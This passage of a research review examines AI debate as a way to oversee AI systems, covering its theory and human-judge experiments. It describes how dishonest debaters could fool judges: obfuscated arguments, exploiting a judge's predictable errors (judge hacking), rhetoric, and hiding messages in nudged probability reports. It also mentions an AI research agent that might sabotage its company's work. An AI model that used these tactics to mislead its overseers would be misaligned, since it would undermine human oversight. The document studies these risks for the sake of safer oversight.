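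Both proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the false step, however well Alice has hidden it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have realistic limits, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters have the resources to verify. Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, works for limited debaters, but Alice has to write out her argument in full detail. In the software example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

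The proofs make an equally strong assumption about the judge, treating the person as a black-box oracle whose answers count as the truth. They show that a debate can arrive at the verdict this judge would reach after working through a gigantic argument. If the judge believes that a claim with seven links must be well supported, that belief counts as correct, and so does any conclusion that follows from it. Some versions allow for random noise in the answers, but not for systematic error.

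*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) leaves open whether honesty wins and offers a mathematical framework for studying when it does. In practice, the first big obstacle was the debaters' limits rather than the judge's.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

One dishonest strategy, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated argument, survived all their changes to the rules. Alice builds a long argument with a few false steps, and neither she nor Bob knows where they are. Bob may be certain that her conclusion is wrong, because he has a good argument for the opposite answer. But the rules require him to attack a particular step, and he can only insist that one of them must be false.

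The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, so it must have smaller factors, but finding them is far harder. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that no factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. At least one of these is false, but Bob, her honest opponent, would have to factor the number to be sure which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose in the same way, and after repeated splits the judge nearly always ends up checking a small range that contains no factor.

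Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing, so a failure to find the flaw means little. They worry more about physics. For every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, they thought it was possible to build a dishonest argument they could not tell from an honest one.

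An AI could easily learn this strategy. Alice picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that it supports her answer, then repeats the process to support the sub-claim. If her answer is wrong and she uses ten independent sub-claims, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. She has almost certainly included a false premise that makes the rest easy to defend, and she doesn't need to know which one it is.

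Honest arguments can look just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano drew up two, and each already had about 30 steps with less than half of it filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on the smallest questions, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. They also point out that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they can't write out a case that a layperson could check step by step, because part of their confidence comes from experience.

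### An opponent who gives odds

In prover–estimator debate, a newer protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice still splits her claim into parts, but Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a part where she believes his estimate is wrong and commits to whether it is too high or too low. They continue with that part, and at the lowest level they compare Bob's estimate with the judge's answer. If neither debater can locate the flaw in an argument, Bob wins.

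Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is very probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats this one level down, it is off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so obfuscation barely increases it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find estimates that Alice cannot reliably fault, using computation comparable to hers, as long as each claim has only a few parts. Each extra part multiplies their bound on his computation by more than eight.

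The drawback is that Bob can also defeat true claims. By giving slightly low probabilities to many parts, he can make a correct but delicate argument look unlikely. An honest Alice can therefore count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong,

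P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

even if the errors tend to occur together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. So if each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, a single bad one would overturn the majority. In that case ρ is 50, and at 5% the formula guarantees nothing.

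The protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. An honest Bob can, on average, defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable, but he will also defeat true claims that have no stable argument. Even with stability, the guaranteed reward for honesty is small. With ρ at 4 and five levels of splitting, the main theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of 1/4,096, in a game whose last round alone can be worth up to 1. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability that had invalidated the theorem.

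*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the protocol. If Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, Bob can demonstrate this and she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part of it at random, with odds he calculates from the argument's structure. Suppose Alice falsely claims that most papers support her and lists two-thirds of all the papers as favourable. At least a quarter of those listed must be false entries, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one at random, even if he does not know which they are. The new protocol also makes honesty the best strategy on each question, whereas the earlier one guaranteed this only on average.

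The chance of catching a lie shrinks with every level of splitting. With five levels it may be as low as one in 1,024, so developers would have to run the debate thousands of times to be confident of catching one. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To improve on this, designers would have to assume something about how people judge, which the theory has not yet done.

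UK AISI's research agenda describes prover–estimator debate as untested and calls for trials with people. It also proposes experiments to measure how much small changes to a debate alter its outcome, because researchers may be unable to prove that real arguments are stable.

### A judge who is wrong in predictable places

These protocols all take the judge's answers as correct. Suppose instead that a judge gets 2% of small questions wrong. On a question picked at random, the judge errs 2% of the time, which sounds harmless. But a debater does not pick at random. If an honest argument depends on 100 small questions and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge gets at least one of them wrong is

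1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A dishonest Bob who can predict the judge will steer the debate to a question the judge would get wrong, and win. Alice can exploit the same weakness by building a false argument whose only false step is one the judge would accept. Bob may then correctly object to that step and still lose.

The 87% figure is illustrative and depends on how many questions a debater can reach and how well it knows the judge. With an error rate of 0.2%, the figure would be 18%. If all the judge's errors came from a single misconception, most debates would be safe, but those that touched on it would nearly always give a debater an error to exploit. Training would help debaters find these errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which reports experiments with AI judges, calls judge hacking the default outcome of debate training with current models and protocols unless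 developers restrict the debaters.

The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues is also vulnerable to systematic error by the judge. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They argue that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some mistakes. The second claim fails if the judge reliably rewards certain falsehoods. According to *Can we trust the judge?*, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding Alice fixed while training Bob to find flaws in her answers that a person might miss. This would make Bob a better critic, but a judge with a firm misconception could still reject his criticism.

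Hilton and Irving's 2025 proposal tries to make the rules tolerate such errors. They assume that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. Bob commits to a rule that selects at most a fraction ε of all questions, and whenever one of those questions comes up, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. Alice therefore needs an argument that would survive the loss of any such set of answers. If Bob can reject one answer, an argument that needs all 100 of its steps will fail, while one that needs support from only two-thirds of 99 papers can survive. For debaters with unlimited computing power, Hilton and Irving expect Alice to win exactly when an argument this robust exists.

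Nobody could write a rule that covers every possible question, so Hilton and Irving would save a copy of Bob near the start, which they call Cliff, and ask it about each question as it arises. They would test Cliff on a random sample of questions to make sure that it does not reject too many.

A judge's measured error rate depends on which questions are sampled. People might get 2% of everyday questions wrong but half of the strange ones that trained debaters bring them. Hilton and Irving raise this problem themselves. Developers can record the questions that come up in debates, but they still have to assume the judge's error rate on them.

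A reader of the proposal raised a more basic difficulty, that measuring ε requires somebody to know the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody does. One reply is to give a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and see how often they disagree with the ordinary judges. This would reveal errors that extra effort corrects, but not those that experts share with everyone else. Another is to raise ε until true claims fail too often for the work to progress, then lower it a little. That is practical, but the resulting figure would measure how much caution a developer can tolerate, which may have little to do with how often the judge is wrong.

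A small fraction of all questions can include every question on a narrow subject. Questions about ibuprofen make up far less than 2% of what people ask, so Bob could reject every answer about it and leave Alice with none to use in her argument. The rule could therefore block true claims on narrow subjects, where people often need an expert.

### More judges

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata use the term judge hacking in their 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they call urgently for solutions. They want researchers to measure how accurate judges are on the worst claims a debater can steer towards, because good average accuracy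 offers little protection if the debater chooses the question. They also argue on theoretical grounds that juries of diverse judges could reduce the problem.

Extending the 2% example to juries that decide by majority vote shows why diversity matters so much.

| Jury | Chance of a wrong verdict on one question | Chance of at least one wrong verdict among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2% | 87% |
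| Three judges with independent errors | 0.12% | 11% |
| Five judges with independent errors | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| Any number of judges, with half of each judge's errors common to all | At least 1% | At least 63% |

Five independent judges almost close the gap, but no number of judges can outvote an error that they all make. *SLMJury* (2026) expresses this limit in a formula. For K judges who each err at a rate ε, the variance of the jury's error is

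(1/K) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1) · r]

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If r is 0.3, even an enormous jury keeps 30% of a single judge's variance.

Recruiting people of different ages and politics may not be enough, because they could all share the habit of trusting a page with links. A judge who opens the links would help. But if only one judge in five does so and finds that a page does not support the claim, the other four can outvote that judge under simple majority rule. If the judges talk before voting, the one who checked might persuade the others, or be persuaded by them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open how well a jury's confidence tracks its accuracy, how diverse it should be, whether its members should deliberate and whether some should be AI systems. Carro and colleagues have begun to test all four questions.

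### True statements that mislead

Debaters can also mislead a judge using only true statements. Alice might point out that ibuprofen and ACE inhibitors act on different enzymes, that shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription and that millions of people take it. Bob gains nothing by attacking any of these statements, yet together they suggest the wrong answer. After Barnes and Christiano encountered this tactic, they added a question to every round about which answer is better, given what both sides have just said. Bob can choose to debate that question and explain why Alice's facts do not support her conclusion.

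Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a problem that this question would miss, because the verdict is correct. In their example, Alice proves that a bridge is unsafe, but she selects evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody asked about the cause, so her opponent, Bob, has no reason to object. Similarly, a pharmacy chain's chatbot could correctly recommend paracetamol over ibuprofen but mention only the chain's own brand.

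Holland and colleagues calculate how much Alice could convey this way in doubly-efficient debate, where she reports a long series of probabilities and Bob can challenge any report that is too far from the truth. She nudges every report slightly up if the hidden message is "yes" and slightly down if it is "no", while staying within the tolerance. This hardly changes her chance of winning. Each nudge reveals very little, but the total information grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the nudge, so a long enough record reveals much of the message.

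A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge a run of reports that lean the same way. Over 100 rounds, he can expose a lean about a tenth the size of one he could prove from a single report. The judge has to do more checking, and the remedy covers only this way of hiding a message.

Their result concerns the information in the record, and they did not test whether a human judge would absorb it. The hidden message in their model is also true, so a judge who picked it up might be better informed. The result does not show that honest debaters will manipulate their judges, but the proofs about correct verdicts do not guarantee anything about what else a judge comes to believe.

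### Where knowing the source would help

Checking sources protects a judge best against false evidence at the end of a debate, such as an invented quotation or documentation for the wrong version, because the opponent has already pointed to the place to look. This suits people's habits fairly well, since Wineburg and McGrew's students searched most readily when they had a definite question.

Checking sources would also remove some of the predictable errors that judge hacking relies on. If a judge trusts any organisation with a medical-sounding name, Alice can base her case on the American College of Pediatricians, but a minute of lateral reading would stop this from working. Checking would not remove errors unrelated to sources, such as the misunderstood question that decided one of Irving and Askell's informal debates.

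Opening the links does little to expose an obfuscated argument, since every page may be genuine and nearly every step true. Knowing how the debater reached its conclusion might help somewhat more, because, as Barnes and Christiano note, an obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief. But an honest expert often has to rebuild an argument for a lay judge too, so a mismatch is only weak evidence of dishonesty. A judge could instead rely on the speaker's track record. Someone who knows that a pharmacist has been right about hundreds of drug combinations can reasonably accept her advice without following the chemistry. Debate does not rely on this kind of trust, because a system that has been honest so far may still gain by lying later.

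Stable arguments depend on provenance in a less obvious way. An argument that counts papers works if the judge can recognise a bad paper when Bob presents it. But a paper from a fake journal, or one of 40 that reanalyse the same faulty data, may look sound on the page, so the judge may need to know where it came from to see that it is bad.

Checking the evidence would not expose a hidden message like the one about the bridge, because the evidence is real. The judge would need to know more about the speaker. The judge knows that both debaters are trying to win, but not what other aims they might have. Learning that a pharmacy chain runs the chatbot would make most people wary about brand names. But if the system had picked up its second aim by accident in training, there would be no owner behind that aim for the judge to look up.

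## How accurately people judge AI debates

The theorems take the judge's answers as given, so we need experiments to find out how often people reach the right verdict. In an early study, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues had some people argue for the right and wrong answers to hard questions about long texts while others judged. Neither one-turn debate nor a version with two turns significantly improved judges' accuracy, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) recounts.

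### Debates about a hidden story

Debate looked much better a year later in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which used longer exchanges about a story that the judge could not read. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The researchers used science fiction stories and kept questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and everyone got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, since one quotation might have settled those.

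Two debaters read the story, which averaged about 28,000 characters, and each defended one of two answers. Because the stories were fiction, judges could not fall back on what they already knew, and in 91% of debates they began between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, so the two sides together could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story in each round. The judge could comment and ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and then either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round. The judge's score was

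log₂(p) − 0.05·t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who stopped at 80% scored −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong, before the penalty, so it was costly to feign certainty. The scores decided places on a leaderboard but did not affect pay.

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text.

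Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debate and consultancy. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or right after switching sides, so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of the errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect better honest debaters to make fewer mistakes and better consultants to hide evidence more effectively, so the accuracy gap between the formats should widen as AI systems improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions an experiment in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate, which supports the consultancy half of this prediction.

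When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. They introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so the judges had more practice. If the extra practice mattered, it probably helped consultancy and made debate's advantage look smaller.

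In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AIs made human judges more accurate. Judges were right 88% of the time after debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 76% after consultancy and 60% with no help. The team also made the debaters more persuasive by having them generate several arguments and keeping the one an AI judge found most convincing. This made judges more accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. The result is encouraging for debate as a training method, since training would also make both sides more persuasive.

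### What a checked quotation does for the judge

In both experiments, software compared the debaters' quotations with the story and marked the exact matches. Michael's judges saw these matches highlighted in yellow and listed in story order in a side panel. They could therefore be sure a quotation was genuine without checking it themselves, just as the player in Irving and colleagues' picture game can trust a guaranteed pixel.

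Highlighting verified quotations takes away one of the easiest ways to cheat, inventing a quotation, which worked so well for Wen and colleagues' trained reading model. A debater in Michael's experiment could still invent a line, but it would lack the yellow highlighting. Li and Aral's experiment with orange and green text suggested that people notice a colour more readily than they check a source, so highlighting suits human judges. Khan's team found that AI judges tended to credit unverified quotations as well, despite warnings, until the researchers improved the instructions.

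The software checks only the wording of a quotation. A debater can quote half of a conversation, or a character who is lying, and the opponent then has to find the passage that corrects the false impression. The opponent does not always do so. Khan and colleagues read through the debates that judges got wrong and attributed two-thirds of the errors to the honest side's poor choice of quotations.

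A checked quotation is also more conclusive in fiction than elsewhere, because the story is the final authority on what happened in it. For the ibuprofen question, the same software could show that a web page contains the words "no interaction". The judge would still have to decide whether to believe that page and whether the sentence is about ACE inhibitors. An opponent could help with both, but only by citing more sources that the judge would have to weigh.

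It is hard to say how much of the 84% or the 88% is due to checking the quotations. Michael's team ran no debates without it, so the experiment measures how much an opponent helps when the quotations in both formats are genuine. If quotations could be false, an opponent might help more, because there would be more to expose, or might help less, because the judge could not tell whose quotation to believe.

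### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied debates about COVID-19, a subject people have strong feelings about, unlike a science fiction story they have never read. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles.

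In each three-round debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both copies cited relevant sources the researchers had given them, and the judge could question either copy. In the consultancy version, a single copy argued for an assigned verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

| | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
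|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. This advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and only 4.7 for sceptics, where it was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but its advantage was smaller among sceptics because consultancy helped them and harmed mainstream judges. The difference between the groups is uncertain, since a test of whether the effect of the format depended on prior beliefs did not reach significance.

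In consultancy, a single confident AI often misled judges who started out right. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, judges kept that answer only 49% of the time, and mainstream judges only 40%. Judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer. The consultants' arguments evidently influenced judges, who were not very good at telling a consultant who was right from one who was wrong. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

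Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy than consultancy did, though not a good one. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying they were 50% sure. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which is worse than that baseline. In both formats, people who said they were more than 80% sure were the most overconfident, and Michael's judges had a similar weakness.

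The team also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges, so the results for human judges cover only one topic. The analysis covers verdicts and confidence, and it is unclear whether judges looked up any sources the debaters cited.

### When people know little about the subject

Carro and colleagues came closer to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, including mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three turns of up to 100 words. The debates had no hidden text or checked quotations.

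The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments. In the basic debate experiment, each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. By design, about half of the participants held a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. A person with that belief would tend to favour other false statements about supersonic flight.

Reading a debate significantly raised people's accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not rise with consultancy, where it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. People often started out wrong, and reading two opposing cases corrected more mistakes than it caused.

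The final accuracy is less impressive than the improvement. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 53 were right after the debate, and 92 people guessing by coin flip would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The debate and consultancy groups also started ten points apart. Afterward, the debate group was about nine points more accurate, but a gap of that size between groups this small could easily be chance. The results are consistent with debate helping people who are badly misinformed, but they don't establish that it makes them reliable.

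Some of these statements would have been easy to check. One pair concerned an accident in 2000 that damaged the market for supersonic flight, and the false version said it happened on a test flight. A search for "supersonic crash 2000" quickly turns up the Air France Concorde that crashed after leaving Paris with passengers on board. After debates on subjects like this, about four in ten people still chose the false statement. For a claim that reference works cover well, a minute of lateral reading would probably have helped the judge more than 600 words of argument.

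Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one statement helped people judge a related one. Accuracy was 50.6% on the statements people saw before the debate and 58.4% on the different statements they saw after it. The final accuracy was almost the same as in the basic experiment, which they take as a sign that the benefit carries over. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, so the evidence is weak.

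### Votes and discussions

Combining several people's verdicts gave the best results in the study. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. They calculated these results from verdicts they had already collected rather than running separate voting experiments.

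Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so a simple vote added about one percentage point and a vote weighted by confidence added about four. If there were 72 groups, which is consistent with the percentages, the weighted vote gave the right verdict in 47 groups and the simple vote in 45.

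A majority vote should be only slightly more accurate than a single judge when each judge is only moderately accurate. If three judges are each right 61.3% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 67% of the time. To do much better, a developer would need better judges, or far more of them with few errors in common.

Weighting votes by confidence makes sense because confident judges were more accurate. Only 28% of judges put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate, but they were right 75% of the time. This relationship could change once debaters train against a jury weighted this way. A debater who made a judge feel certain would gain both the vote and extra weight for it, and clinical vocabulary might make judges feel certain as effectively as good evidence does.

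Discussing a debate afterward did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, the debate raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Small groups then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, after which accuracy was 62.2%. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

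Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate added little information and could still confuse them. None of the three small open models improved, and the accuracy of one, Gemma, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

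To imitate people with wrong beliefs, the researchers also instructed AI judges to take a true or false general view of each topic. When the assigned view was false, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges were told both to answer from the assigned view and to give it up for sufficiently good reasons, so these figures may partly reflect how each model resolved the conflict between those instructions.

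AI judges were more likely to change their answers during a discussion when they were outnumbered, and people might be too. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a copy that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, whereas copies in the majority changed theirs 8% of the time. When the verdict had to be unanimous, the figures were 54% and 5%. Requiring unanimity also lowered overall accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and most of the loss was in panels where two of the three copies had started with the correct answer.

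Minority judges in these panels of identical copies changed their answers more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%). Panels that mixed different AI models and demographic personas did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, and their minority judges were more likely to change their answers when they were wrong than when they were right. Because both the models and the personas varied, the experiment cannot show which kind of variety helped. Adding more judges did not significantly improve accuracy in any format.

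If people behave like the copies of Claude, a jury member who is the only one to open the links may give in during the discussion, and requiring the jury to agree would make this more likely. The human groups did not show such a decline, but they did not have to agree.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

Liu and colleagues studied how much presentation alone can sway a judge. They recruited 400 people, kept 369 after excluding those who failed a comprehension check or read implausibly fast, and had each one judge a single debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Over six turns, the debaters introduced the case, argued and replied to each other. The judges had not read the story. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents for naming the culprit.

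The debates covered four stories in 68 versions. Four versions were plain. In the others, one side used one of four techniques: repeating an early impression to anchor the judge, padding the case with extra material, using logical fallacies, or using technical jargon. The team gave each technique sometimes to the side with the culprit and sometimes to the side with the innocent suspect, so that its effect would not depend on which side was right.

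To analyse the verdicts, the researchers fitted a formula for the chance that a judge sided with the first speaker:

P(judge picks the first speaker) = σ(α + β·X)

X is 1 if the first speaker used a technique, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 in a plain debate. σ is the logistic function, α reflects how often the first speaker wins a plain debate, and β measures the technique's effect on the verdict. On average, using a technique moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

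The estimated effects of individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding. None was significant alone, because only a fraction of the judges saw each technique, and there was no sign that some worked better than others. Liu and colleagues therefore have good evidence that this kind of rhetoric influences people, but not that any particular technique, such as jargon or padding, does.

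The researchers' selection of debates probably made the effect larger. Before recruiting anyone, they showed each manipulated debate to six AI models. They kept it if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise rewrote it. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of jargon or padding in an ordinary debate. They could still understate the effect of a trained debater's arguments, because training would also select for persuasiveness, and much more thoroughly.

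A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the techniques. The researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's arguments and left the other side's as they were in the plain debate. In a real debate, an opponent could point out a straw man or tell the judge that three paragraphs of jargon contain no evidence, and the case for debate rests on such replies. The experiment shows that people respond to rhetoric when nobody objects to it, but not how much of the effect would remain after a good objection.

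Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. The first speaker thus won 63% of the verdicts when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, so being right seems to have hardly helped it. By comparison, the first speaker won 67% of verdicts when it used a manipulative technique and 50% when its opponent did.

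However, the accuser of the real culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories. If the innocent suspects looked guiltier in the second pair, the result would be the same without any effect of order. The innocent suspects were also hard to clear, because the researchers had picked the ones readers most often thought guilty. Isolating the effect of order would require running each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did.

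After giving a verdict, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and on which side. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the rhetoric may have protected them, or people who had already voted against a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

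Some participants also explained their verdicts. Those who wrote about physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who wrote about matters such as motive or opportunity were right 46% of the time. Concentrating on physical evidence might make judges more accurate, and Liu and colleagues suggest testing this. The difference might also come from the stories, if physical evidence pointed clearly to the culprit in some and not in others.

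### Why the results differ

| | Evidence available to judges | Judges' starting point | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Checked quotations from a hidden story | No opinion | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Checked quotations from a hidden story | 60% right | 88% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing supplied sources | 63% right before debate | 70% | 60% |
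| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | 41% right before debate | 58% | 49% |
| Liu and colleagues | Arguments drawn from a hidden story | Not measured | 63% or 41%, depending on who spoke first | Not tested |

Judges did best in the two experiments with checked quotations. This favors the case for provenance, but Liu's results suggest that checked quotations don't explain the whole pattern. Liu's debaters were told to stick to the facts of the story, so their evidence was supposed to be sound, yet judges did little better than chance overall. Those judges could not ask about the evidence or see the original wording, and genuine evidence may help only when judges can do both.

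Practice probably matters too. Michael's judges took part in many debates over several months and learned the right answer after each one, so they could see which arguments had fooled them and adjust. Carro's judges read one debate each, and Liu's judged one after a practice round. A company could train its raters this way on questions with known answers, though the training might not prepare them for other kinds of questions.

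Prior beliefs explain some of the difference too. A judge with no opinion about a story only needs to learn something, whereas a person who thinks supersonic airliners never flew has to change their mind. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies missing information, and use this to explain why their AI judges gained less than Khan's. Their human judges gained slightly more when they started out unsure, but the difference was not significant. Rahman's results only partly fit this explanation, because debate also helped people with strong prior beliefs.

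The gap in knowledge between debaters and judges also varied. With a hidden story, the debaters had facts that the judge could not otherwise know. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped AI judges in its experiments only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A hidden story guarantees that advantage, but it also makes the task easier in one respect. Once the debaters reveal the evidence, the judge can understand it as well as they can, whereas a judge of advanced chemistry might see all the evidence and still not understand it.

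In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Judges could therefore reason by elimination, since any serious flaw in one case counted in favour of the other. On an open research question, however, both answers might be wrong. An AI system choosing its own position would also usually defend the answer it thought correct, which should give it an advantage over its opponent.

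Assigned positions matter even more for consultancy. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right only half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy this way to represent the worst case for RLHF, in which the system is as likely to mislead the rater as to inform them. Debate's ten-point advantage is over that worst case. If a chatbot were right about 95% of medication questions, a patient who accepted every answer would be right more often than any judge in the table. Always agreeing is no use for training, however, because it rewards wrong answers as much as right ones.

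None of the debaters had been trained by reinforcement learning on human verdicts. Michael's debaters were people, and the AI debaters in the other experiments followed written instructions, though Khan's experiment also involved some selection of arguments. The human debaters were probably closest to the practised liars Irving and Askell wanted for such experiments, because experienced competitors spent months trying to climb a leaderboard for winning with the wrong answer. Judges still reached 84% accuracy against them, which is perhaps the best evidence that debate can withstand some deliberate deception, although only 19 people took part and the quotations were genuine.

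All of these were also free-form debates, in which the debaters could argue as they liked within a length limit. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this format. Free-form debates don't follow the recursive rules, so experiments with them provide little evidence for or against the theorems about recursive debate.

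### Average accuracy and the worst question

A judge with an average accuracy of 84% could have a 16% chance of error on every question, or could always get the same 16 questions in 100 wrong. Judge hacking is a much greater danger with the second kind of judge.

Whether a low average is good enough for training also depends on whether judges make independent errors or the same ones. Suppose judges are right 57.6% of the time, as Carro's were. If their errors are independent, the majority vote of 101 such judges would be right about 94% of the time. If nearly all of them get the same 42% of questions wrong, the majority would still be right only about 58% of the time.

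To tell these cases apart, researchers need many verdicts on the same debate. Carro's basic experiment spread about 92 people over 100 pairs of statements, or roughly one person per pair. That works well for estimating an average but poorly for finding the statements that mislead almost everyone. Liu's team had about 90 judges per story, but only four stories. Rahman's experiment, with 448 debates on up to 121 claims, falls in between. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average performance, not the worst claims a debater could steer towards.

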